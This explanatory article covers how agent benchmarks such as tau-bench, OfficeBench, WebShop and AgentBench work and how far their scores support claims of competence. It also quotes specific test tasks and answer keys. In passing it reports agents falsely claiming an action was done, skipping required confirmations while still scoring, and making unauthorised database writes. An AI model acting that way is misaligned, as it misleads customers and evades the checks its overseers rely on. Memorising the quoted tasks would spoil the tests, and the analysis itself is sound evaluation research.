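# What tool-use and multi-step agent benchmarks measure: tau-bench, OfficeBench, WebShop and AgentBench

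## How an interactive agent benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. Many benchmarks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are lists of questions. In MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, the model picks a letter, a program checks it against the answer key, and the next question starts afresh. An interactive agent benchmark instead gives the AI system a job, such as returning a purchase, editing a spreadsheet or finding a pair of shoes in a simulated shop. The job takes many steps, and each step changes what the system can see and do at the next one.

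Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, warns that mistakes can "propagate and compound" over a multi-step run. If a job takes seven steps, each step goes right 95% of the time and no error can be fixed, the whole job succeeds about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). On a seven-question quiz with the same accuracy per question, the average score would still be 95%. Agents sometimes notice and fix their errors, so the loss can be smaller.

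Interactive tasks also take many model calls. AgentBench, a collection of eight simulated settings, has 1,091 test tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AgentBench* that running them takes about 13,000 calls, roughly as many as MMLU. Because MMLU needs only one call per exam question, AgentBench covers about a twelfth as many separate problems with the same number of calls.

### The parts

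An interactive agent benchmark tests an agent, which is a language model together with the program that lets it take actions in a loop. That program, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tool definitions, memory and control loop. A score measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic stresses, so the same model can get different scores in different scaffolds.

Every task has an instruction. In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated online shop, the agent receives the whole instruction, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and cost less than 90 dollars. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service test, a second language model called the simulated user plays the customer from an instruction the agent can't see. The agent must find out what the customer wants through conversation while obeying a written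 set of rules called the domain policy.

The environment is the simulated system on which the agent acts, such as a database, a web shop, a computer or a house. In most of these tests the agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as cancelling an order by its number or reading a file by its name. The environment runs the function and returns an observation, such as a customer record, a page of search results or an error message. The range of possible actions varies a good deal between benchmarks. A WebShop agent can only type a search or choose a button. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which tests office automation, has nine applications, including Word, Excel, email and a calendar, and the agent must switch to an application before using its operations.

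An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first message to the stop signal or the step limit. In tau-bench the simulated user sends the stop signal, in WebShop the agent ends the episode by clicking "buy", and in OfficeBench the agent calls an operation that submits the task. The limits are 30 agent actions in tau-bench and 50 steps in OfficeBench, which also fails any agent that repeats the same operation five times in a row. For AgentBench, Liu and colleagues separate normal completion from four other endings, in which the agent runs out of turns or keeps repeating itself, breaks the required format, picks an action that does not exist, or exceeds the length of text the model can read. A failure rate alone does not distinguish an agent that had no idea what to do from one that wrote a sensible command in the wrong format.

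The last part is the grader, the program that turns a finished episode into a number.

### One episode from start to grade

In an invented customer service example, a language model plays a customer named Ana Ruiz. According to her script, she bought a kettle and a toaster in one order, wants to return only the kettle, and wants the money back on her card. The agent cannot see the script. It has tools that find a customer by email address, read an order and return an item, and a page of rules. One rule allows returns within 30 days of delivery. Another requires the agent to read the details back to the customer and get a yes before it changes anything.

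The simulated customer opens with a complaint about a kettle. The agent asks for an email address (step 1) and passes it to the first tool (step 2), which returns two order numbers. The agent reads one order and finds a lamp (step 3), then reads the other and finds the kettle and the toaster, delivered 12 days ago (step 4). It describes the return and asks for confirmation (step 5). The customer agrees. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the kettle's item number and the card (step 6), and the environment marks the kettle as "return requested". The agent tells the customer to expect 34 dollars (step 7). The customer has no more questions and sends the stop signal.

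The grader now compares the shop's database with the answer key, which is annotated as the correct outcome. Here the key is a copy of the database with this one return and no other change. The two match, so the episode scores 1. This is called final-state grading because the grader checks only the state at the end of the episode, not the steps that led there. The detour through the lamp order doesn't affect the score, and neither does the pleasantness of the conversation. The episode would have scored 0 if the agent had also returned the toaster, or if the agent, without calling the tool, had told Ana that the return had gone through. Anthropic makes the same distinction between an agent's message that it has booked a flight and a reservation in the database.

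If the agent had skipped step 5 and returned the kettle without asking, the database would look the same, and the agent would pass despite breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in tau-bench: a full mark may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. They accepted it to get a grader that is fast and needs no human judgement. The script must also be specific enough to lead to only one correct final database. If Ana's script did not name the card, the simulated customer might choose a gift card on one run and the card on the next, and the key would match only one of them.

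### The decision process in words and symbols

The WebShop and AgentBench papers both describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model that AI research adopted from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. Each action the robot takes changes the state of the world, perhaps partly by chance, and the robot then receives an observation that usually reveals only part of the new state. A reward measures how well the robot is doing. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

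The robot does need the past, because it cannot see the state. In one of their examples, it is in a row of four squares and can recognise only the third, which is the goal. It is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and walls stop it at either end. If it still does not see the goal, the chances are now 10% that it is in the first square, 45% the second and 45% the fourth. Its surroundings look the same as before, so its estimate improves only because it remembers moving. A language model agent does not have to calculate these probabilities, but it needs the same kind of memory. OfficeBench provides this by including the full history of actions and results in the prompt at every step.

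Kaelbling and colleagues write the process as a list of six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The benchmark papers use a slightly different six, (S, A, T, R, U, O), in which O is simply the set of observations and U is new. In the kettle episode they correspond to the following:

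- S, the states: the contents of the shop's database, together with Ana's script and the conversation so far.
- A, the actions: every tool call and every message that the agent could send.
- T, the transitions: how the database changes after a tool call, and how Ana replies to a message.
- R, the reward: 1 if the final database matches the answer key, otherwise 0.
- U, the instructions: Ana's script and those of all the other customers.
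- O, the observations: what the tools return and what Ana says.

For tau-bench, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the state into a database part and a user part, S = S(database) ⊗ S(user), and divides actions and observations the same way. A tool call on a given database always has the same result, but the user's replies are sampled from a language model, so two runs of one task can diverge even if the agent behaves identically. WebShop's transitions are all deterministic, so any difference between two runs must come from the agent. A successor to tau-bench, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives the user tools too, which makes it a process with two actors. OfficeBench defines the state more loosely, as the application the agent has open. The open application determines which operations are available, but their effects also depend on the contents of the files.

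The tau-bench reward is a product, r = r(database) × r(messages). The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the answer key, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. The reward is therefore 1 if both conditions are met and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average reward over N episodes, (r₁ + … + r_N) / N, which equals the share of episodes with a reward of 1.

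| Benchmark | Year and authors | Environments | Number of tasks | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2022, Yao and colleagues | One simulated shop with 1.18 million products | 12,087 instructions, 500 of them in the test set | Type, attributes, options and price of the purchase, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| AgentBench | 2023, Liu and colleagues | Eight, including an operating system, a database and a household | 269 for development, 1,091 for testing | Varies: success, correct answers, game results or progress, single steps |
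| tau-bench | 2024, Yao and colleagues | Two: a retailer and an airline | 115 retail, 50 airline | Final database, and required facts in the agent's messages |
| OfficeBench | 2024, Wang and colleagues | One office computer with nine applications | 300 | Saved files, emails and calendar entries |

WebShop is also one of AgentBench's eight environments, with 200 test tasks, so good results on both benchmarks are partly the same evidence counted twice.

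### From a score to a claim of competence

A benchmark result has the form "the agent passed 60% of the tasks". A shop manager wants to know something else, namely whether the agent is competent at customer service. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a formula for this gap from the theory of psychological testing: M ∧ A → I. The measurement M supports the inference I only together with further assumptions A. On this view validity belongs to a particular conclusion from the scores, never to the benchmark by itself, and one failed assumption can bring the conclusion down even if the others hold. For interactive agent benchmarks the assumptions come to six premises:

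1. The tasks require the ability that their authors say they test.
2. The grader passes finished tasks and no others.
3. The tasks are numerous and representative enough.
4. The result repeats.
5. The simulated user behaves like a person.
6. The ability survives a change of tools and setting.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call the first two task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in two directions, so a low score can be as misleading as a high one. A shortcut can let an incapable agent pass, as when a program that returned nothing passed tau-bench tasks whose correct outcome was no change,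 while a broken tool or a faulty answer key can make a capable agent fail.

Premise 3 depends on more than the number of tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score carries over to new problems of the same kind: the test data are independent of the model (for example, it did not train on them), randomly sampled, and numerous enough. WebShop split its instructions at random. But developers and their annotators made up the tau-bench and OfficeBench tasks rather than drawing them at random from the requests of real customers or office workers. Statistics can then support a claim about more tasks of the sort that these people would write. Whether such tasks cover the whole job is a question of content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as covering the full scope of an ability and not merely the part that is easy to measure. Premise 4 cannot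 make up for gaps in coverage because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of the ability.

Premise 5 matters for tau-bench and its successors. Researchers can test it directly, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does by comparing human and simulated customers on the same tau-bench tasks. WebShop and OfficeBench avoid the problem by giving the agent the whole request at the start, but this means they don't test conversation.

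How much premise 6 must establish depends on the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case from image recognition in which researchers built a new version of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Whether agents behave in the same way is an empirical question. If they do, the manager could use a benchmark to choose the better of two agents, but it could still be a poor guide to how many customers that agent will fail.

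Good evidence for each premise may not be enough to support a conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences can be combined only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. Suppose one study shows that an agent repeats its results in the retail tasks, and another shows that real customers resemble simulated ones when a different agent handles airline bookings. Even together, these studies don't show how consistently the first agent would serve real shoppers. Reynolds gives the example of legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by language models) based on how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

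## Airline and retail customer service under written rules

Tau-bench has two domains, one in which the agent serves an online retailer's customers and one in which it serves airline passengers. Premise 1 is that the tasks require the ability they are said to test, so we need to identify that ability.

### What the tasks ask of an agent

Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the domain policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one correct final state of the database. The agent has the policy in its prompt from the start, but it has to look up facts in the database and learn the customer's wishes through conversation. Each task therefore tests whether the agent can gather this information and use it to reach that state while following the policy.

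Tests such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard give a model a request that contains everything it needs and check whether it can turn that request into a correct function call. In tau-bench, the agent must also work out which call to make, for which items, and whether the rules allow any call.

In an airline example from the paper, a passenger named Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. She has a basic economy ticket, which the rules don't allow passengers to change. The agent has a tool for changing flights, and a model that simply matched requests to functions would use it anyway. The rules do allow passengers to cancel a basic economy ticket within 24 hours of booking. The agent's prompt gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the database shows that Mia booked at 6 p.m. the day before, 21 hours earlier. The agent should therefore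 refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. In the sample conversation, Mia decides just to cancel.

### The Mei Davis task

In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who lives in postcode 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she must make both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving for each. The script also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

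The retail rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both. To find that out and act on it, the agent has to do the following:

1. Find Mei's account from her name and postcode, and then the order with the three items.
2. Read the price of the bottle, $54.04, which is what a return would save her.
3. Look up the other versions of the pet bed and the chair, pick the cheapest of each, and add up the price differences, which come to $41.64.
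4. Tell Mei that she can have only one of the two, and give her both amounts.
5. Get her confirmation and return the bottle, which saves her $12.40 more than the exchange.

The answer key contains a single database write. It is a call to the return tool with the order number, the item number of the bottle and Mei's credit card. The key also lists two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's messages. In the paper's notation the reward is r = r_action × r_output, with r_action for the final database and r_output for the required strings. Some possible episodes would score as follows:

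| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both savings and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and says the exchange would save "about 42 dollars" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both savings but exchanges the bed and the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both savings and returns the bottle without asking for confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

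An agent that does four of the five steps well gets the same score as one that never finds the order. The test for r_output is a plain text search, so it penalises harmless rounding and would not catch an agent that gave the right number but wrongly called it a fee.

The table's last row has the same weakness as the kettle example, because a rule affects the reward only if breaking it changes the final database or the required strings. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, reuses the airline tasks from tau-bench's successor with the original reward. A language model also grades how well each agent followed the policy, but this grade doesn't count towards the score. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline episode that received a reward of 1 but scored 85 out of 100 on AgentPex, a program that checks an agent's steps. The agent had cancelled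 a reservation without rereading the record to confirm the change. That lapse did no harm, but the reward would have been the same if the agent had skipped a more important step.

### How the tasks came about

Yao and colleagues built each domain in three stages. They first designed the database schema (the layout of its records), the tools and the policy by hand. They modeled these on real companies but kept them as simple as they could, so that the rules would be easier to keep consistent and the answer keys easier to write.

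To fill the databases, the researchers next wrote one example entry, had GPT-4 write code that generates many more like it, and corrected small bugs in the code by hand. The customers, orders and flights are therefore synthetic.

The last stage, writing the tasks, was the hardest, since each script has to lead to exactly one final database. The researchers drafted a script, let an agent based on GPT-4-turbo attempt the task, read the conversation and revised the script, repeating this until they were certain it was unambiguous. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent never or rarely passed. They could copy and edit the agent's actions to make the answer key, which was easier than writing one from scratch.

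The tau-bench paper acknowledges that relying on GPT-4-turbo in this way may introduce a bias. Tasks were inspected when the model repeatedly failed them, so a wrong answer key that it usually matched would have gone unnoticed. Copying the model's actions into the key makes such a match more likely. The scripts may also suit GPT-4-turbo and related models better than others, because their wording was tuned on its conversations. These points don't show how large the bias is, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between models from different developers.

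### Rules in the code and rules on paper

The agent has 15 tools in the retail domain and 13 in the airline domain. In retail, it can cancel or modify pending orders, return or exchange delivered ones, change addresses and answer questions. In the airline domain, it can book, change and cancel reservations for flights between 20 American cities, and give refunds.

Tau-bench enforces some rules in the code of its tools. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the written policy. An airline passenger's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues deliberately left such rules out of the code because human employees have similar freedom.

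Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted these differences in the airline and retail domains of tau-bench's successor. The first three rows below describe the original benchmark, and the rest give Cao's counts.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that write to the database | 7 | 6 |
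| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Conditional ("if") clauses in the policy | 13 | 24 |
| Checks inside the tools | 32 | 18 |
| Statuses that block further changes | 4 | 1 |
| Warnings in the policy that the tools do not check a rule | 0 | 2 |

In retail, most decisions depend on whether an order's status is "pending" or "delivered". When the agent modifies an order, the status changes, and the tools reject any further attempt. An airline reservation keeps its status after a change, so the agent can change it again. The airline conditions are also more complex. A passenger may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. According to the policy, the tools do not check these conditions, so an agent that misreads them can cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel.

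Errors of this kind are far more common in the airline domain. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded every database write in 2,160 episodes of the successor benchmark. Without added safeguards, the agent wrote to the database during a task that allowed no writes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. Missing checks in the tools are a plausible cause, but perhaps not the only one. The error can occur only in tasks where the agent should change nothing, so a domain with more of these tasks gives the agent more chances to make it.

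Nested conditions also make rules harder to apply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, using artificial policies in which they varied the depth of the conditions but kept the number of task types at five. At depth one, a rule has the form "if A, do B". At greater depths, further conditions lie inside the first, as when the baggage allowance depends on the cabin class and then on the membership tier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75% of the tasks at depth one, 35% at depth two and 6% at depth three. Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, fell much less, from 82% to 62% and then 53%. Because only depth changed, these results are better evidence of the effect of nesting than a comparison of the retail and airline domains, which differ in many ways.

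### Rules with more than one reading

If the rules can reasonably be read as allowing two different outcomes, the grader will mark one of them as an error. An agent can then fail despite having the ability being tested, because it read a sentence differently from the person who wrote the answer key.

Cao found 15 passages in the airline policy and two in the retail policy that can be read in two ways. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on at least one of these passages. None of the retail tasks do, because the retail tools reject the call before the agent can act on either reading.

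Under one airline rule, if a passenger complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the reservation, the agent may offer a certificate worth 50 dollars per passenger after doing so. The rule does not cover passengers who complain but want to keep their booking. The agents that Cao examined usually concluded that these passengers should get nothing, but in two tasks the answer key requires a certificate. Three models each attempted both tasks four times, and only one of the 24 attempts passed.

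Another gap in the policy is similar to the Mia Li example. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it allows upgrades to a higher cabin, where passengers may change flights. It has no rule on whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight. A later revision of the benchmark, τ³-bench, rewrote the customers' scripts in two tasks so that this workaround is right in one and wrong in the other, but left the policy unchanged.

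The seven tasks affected GPT-5 most. It passed 32% of its attempts at them and 64.5% of its attempts at the other airline tasks, for an overall airline score of 60%. The gap for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 was about five points. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply difficult, the strongest model should have had the smallest gap. Evidence from seven tasks is only suggestive, but the wording of the rules supports the same explanation.

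Real companies' rules may leave more room for disagreement. *DRIP-R* (2026) took 50 airline tasks from the successor benchmark and replaced the policy with one based on the rules of Ryanair, a European budget airline. Each task was run with two customer personalities, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different resolutions in 47% of the 100 resulting scenarios. This shows that two capable models often disagree when the rules leave a choice. It does not show how often ordinary requests at Ryanair are ambiguous, because GPT-4.1 had first checked that each task allowed several plausible outcomes under the new policy. Tau-bench tries to avoid such cases, so a good score is weak evidence about how an agent would handle them.

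### Results in 2024

In the original experiments, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had a success rate of 61.2% in the retail domain and 35.2% in the airline domain. A year later, *τ²-Bench* reported higher scores for GPT-4.1, 74% in retail and 56% in airline.

The errors behind the old scores still help to explain what the tasks demand. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed retail episodes of the GPT-4o agent by type of error. In just over half, the agent passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong information, as an agent would in the Mei Davis task if it overlooked a cheaper chair and got the saving wrong. In a quarter, the agent made a wrong decision, typically because it misunderstood or ignored a rule. In about a fifth, it dealt with only part of a request, for example by changing only one of the two orders the customer wanted changed.

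Tasks also became harder as the number of database writes in the answer key rose, as one would expect if each write adds a chance of error. But tasks with more writes also tend to have longer conversations and more requests to remember, so the writes may not be the only cause.

Most of these retail failures came from searching the database badly or losing track of a request. About one in four was mainly a failure to follow the rules. The sample covers one model and one domain, and because it contains only failures, it can't show how many successful episodes depended on the rules.

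### Taking the rules away

Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the agent's prompt while keeping the tasks, tools, simulated customers and answer keys the same. The agent's score should fall if passing a task requires applying rules it could not have guessed.

| Model and domain | With the policy | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | −4.4 |
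| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | −22.4 |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 |

With the policy, GPT-4o's airline score is two points lower here than in the main results, a small difference compared with this drop.

In retail, GPT-4o lost about 7% of its successes when it couldn't see the shop's rules. Much of the retail policy is what a sensible person would assume, such as that a customer can't return something that hasn't arrived yet. The tools also help, because an agent that tries something forbidden often gets an error message and can try something else. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, but under either one the retail score mostly measured common-sense tool use.

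Some retail tasks do depend on the policy. In the Mei Davis task, the tools would block an exchange after a return, but they would give no warning beforehand that the agent had to choose between the two. An agent without the policy might make the exchange first and only then discover that it could no longer return the bottle. Such rules may account for part of the 4.4 points. The test also cannot detect the loss of any rule that does not affect the reward. Without the policy, the agent might stop asking customers to confirm changes to their orders before making them, and its score would stay the same.

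GPT-4o's airline result is very different, since it lost about two-thirds of its successes when the policy was removed. An agent cannot use common sense to work out how many free bags a gold member has in economy, and the tools do not check the number. Rule-following may not explain the whole drop, however, because removing the policy also took away its description of the database and its procedures for each kind of request.

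GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on the airline tasks with and without the policy. GPT-4o did far worse without it, so the rules do matter for these tasks, and GPT-3.5 probably made little use of them even when it had them. Its score with the policy, 10.8%, matches GPT-4o's score without it. Both models may have been passing mainly tasks in which the rules did not affect the outcome.

So the airline tasks tested rule-following only in models that could follow the rules. For weaker models, the score reflected how many tasks they could pass without applying the rules. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the airline domain was partly a difference in rule-following, but a difference between two models as weak as GPT-3.5 might have had little to do with it. This fits Freiesleben and Zezulka's view that validity is a property of a particular conclusion drawn from a benchmark, not of the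 benchmark itself.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the effect of deleting the policy may have changed. A stronger model might pass the retail tasks that depend on the rules and that GPT-4o failed, and deleting the policy would then lower its score by more than 4.4 points. It might also follow more of the airline rules without being given them, especially if its training data included the published policy.

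Liu and colleagues tried training tau-bench's policy into the model, because the policy makes up about 35% of the text that an agent has to process. They gave the agent each request in full at the start, without a conversation. Qwen-3-32B passed 26.96% of the tasks with the policy in its prompt. Without the policy in its prompt, it passed 23.48% after training on 282 successful episodes, and 28.70% when the training also included material generated from the policy. A model can evidently do without the document once it has learned the contents. But they did not test an untrained model without the policy, so the study does not show how many tasks depend on the rules.

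The kind of task also affects how well a pass measures rule-following. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the successor benchmark's tasks into refusal tasks, in which the agent must turn down a forbidden request, and action tasks, in which it must make a change correctly. Passing an action task is better evidence of competence, because a refusal leaves the database unchanged. An agent can therefore pass a refusal task either because it applied the rule or because it got stuck before it could break the rule. To pass an action task, it must find the right reservation and make the right change without making any others.

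## Telecom, banking and voice versions of the customer service test

In the retail and airline tasks, only the agent can change the database. The agent has the rules and its list of tools from the start, and it talks to the customer in typed messages. Each later version of tau-bench removes one of these conveniences, so each tests a different ability. Sierra, which created tau-bench, released the banking and voice versions together in *τ³-Bench* (2026).

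| Version | Released | New part | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | June 2024 | Retail and airline | |
| τ²-bench | June 2025 | Telecom | The customer holds some of the tools needed to solve the problem |
| τ³-bench | March 2026 | Banking | The rules and most of the tools are somewhere in 698 documents |
| τ³-bench | March 2026 | Voice | The conversation is a phone call |

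The 2026 release also corrected many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, so two scores for the same domain can be based on different scripts or answer keys.

### Telecom: repairs by someone else's hands

In the telecom domain, a customer contacts a mobile phone company because, for example, mobile data has stopped working. The agent can read the account and switch on roaming for the line, but it can't see the phone. Only the customer can check the status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to ask the customer to do these things.

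In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues gave the simulated customer a mock phone with 30 functions, half to read its state and half to change it. The agent has 13 separate functions for the company's records. The customer uses the phone only when the agent asks, because a customer who could plan the repair would not need an agent.

The researchers built the tasks from small faults, each defined by three kinds of code. In the airplane mode fault, for example, a setup function switches the mode on, a repair function switches it off using one of the customer's tools, and a check tests whether the phone has service. The faults fall into 15 groups, and a task contains at most one from each group, so no task combines faults that can't occur together. A program then sets up the faults, carries out the repairs, and confirms that the problem persists until the last repair and that the checks then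 pass. Every task therefore has a known solution, without the repeated trial runs that the retail tasks needed.

The method produced 2,285 tasks, and Barres and colleagues put 114 of them, about 5%, into the test. They balanced these by the number of faults and by the customer's complaint. Loss of service accounts for 29 tasks, mobile data for 36 and picture messages for 49. Most tasks contain two to four faults, but ten contain eight or nine, which is presumably rare among real customers. The telecom score is an average over levels of difficulty that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of the share of a phone company's calls that an agent would resolve.

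Unlike in the other domains, the telecom grader runs only the checks and does not compare the whole database with a correct copy. The agent can therefore get the phone working by any method, but it can also make an unnecessary change to the account and still pass, unless one of the checks covers that change.

The researchers wrote the retail and airline policies before the tasks. For telecom, they had language models write the policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, then refined it by hand. The result is closer to a repair manual for the faults in the test. Passing a telecom task shows that the agent can guide another person through a diagnostic procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can recognise a request the rules forbid.

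### Separating the repair from the conversation

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of telecom tasks, well below its retail and airline scores. To separate the difficulty of working out the repairs from that of talking a customer through them, Barres and colleagues also had the agent work alone. They gave it a ticket describing the problem and all the tools, including those on the customer's phone.

| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
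|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, with every tool | about 52% | about 67% |
| Agent guiding the simulated customer | 34% | 42% |
| Difference in points | 18 | 25 |

GPT-4.1 failed nearly half of the tasks even when it operated the phone itself. Difficulty guiding the customer accounts for only about a quarter of its failures in the ordinary test. The share is over 40% for o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Better reasoning helped o4-mini work out repairs, so communication problems made up more of its remaining failures.

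The difference probably overstates how much having to give instructions lowers scores. The ticket also listed the criteria for success, while an agent in the ordinary test has to learn what is wrong by asking. The simulated customer's own mistakes also spoil a few episodes. Long repairs were hard with or without a customer. With one, both models passed almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions, and the advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones.

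In another condition, the agent still worked with the customer but received the full list of correct tool calls for both of them. Scores rose, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. A more detailed manual helped slightly in the ordinary test but lowered scores when the agent already had the list of tool calls, perhaps because the two sets of instructions interfered with each other.

Agents also tended to do better when the script described the customer as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones than when it described a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. When the script gave no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

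### Banking: rules and tools that the agent must find

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank whose rules would fill several hundred pages. The bank's 698 documents cover products such as savings accounts and credit cards, and internal procedures such as those for disputed payments. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can use one only after finding its name and the details it requires. Tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

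In one of the 97 tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. This rule is in the documents, but the customer doesn't mention it. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

The customer's script can also change depending on what the agent does. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer may say they have found one in a jacket pocket. As in retail, the grader checks the final state of the database.

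Shi and colleagues tested agents without the bank's documents, as Yao and colleagues had done with the retail and airline rules. The average score across models fell to about 2%, all of it from two tasks that check whether an agent invents information the bank doesn't have. GPT-4o had lost little in retail without the rules. Agents can't complete the banking tasks on common sense alone, but removing the documents also removes access to most of the tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules matter on their own.

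The best result at release was 25.5%, for GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the documents as files. In another condition, Shi and colleagues put exactly the documents that each task requires into the prompt, and the best score rose to 39.7%. That figure belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, however, so the difference between the two headline numbers mixes the effect of search with a change of model. The effect of search shows up more clearly within each model:

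| Model | Searching by command line | Needed documents supplied | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 15.7 |

Perfect search would thus have added 7 to 16 points for these models, and each would still have failed at least 60% of the tasks. In those failures, the models had the right text but drew the wrong conclusion from it or acted on it wrongly. In one task, the customer wants the savings account with the highest interest rate. Many agents recommended an account whose documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a certain credit card, although another account pays more without it.

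Search still matters, partly because it keeps irrelevant text away from the model. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents into the prompt, no model scored above about 12%, and GPT-5.2 did about half as well as when it had to search for the documents it needed. So the banking tasks partly measure how well a model can pick out about 19 relevant documents from hundreds of similar ones.

Results from later models also suggest that an agent can search less and score higher. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from May 2026, GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and scored 12 points higher. GPT-5.5 searched again when the conversation changed direction, while the weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on those results.

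### Voice: the same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. The tools and databases are unchanged, so voice scores can be compared with text scores on the same tasks. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. The customer and the agent can talk at the same time.

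In the clean condition, callers have American accents and there is no background noise or interruption. The realistic condition adds a range of accents, street or indoor noise, gaps in the signal, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room.

| | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice | xAI voice | Google voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, clean audio | 81% | 76% | 71% | 48% | 45% |
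| Airline, clean audio | 83% | 53% | 48% | 46% | 28% |
| Telecom, clean audio | 90% | 34% | 28% | 58% | 20% |
| Average, clean audio | 85% | 54% | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Average, realistic audio | | | 35% | 38% | 26% |

The text columns involve no audio. GPT-5 reasons before it replies, which a caller would hear as silence, while GPT-4.1 answers immediately. With clean audio, OpenAI's voice agent was only five or six points behind GPT-4.1 in every domain. Most of its gap with GPT-5 may therefore come from the lack of reasoning rather than the audio. The other two agents fit this pattern less well. xAI's, for example, did much better than GPT-4.1 in telecom and much worse in retail.

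Realistic audio lowered scores by another 5 to 14 points. In tests on the retail tasks, the cause of the drop varied by agent. Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only one, while interruptions and other features of natural conversation lowered Google's by 11. The accents were synthetic, so the agents might perform differently with real speakers.

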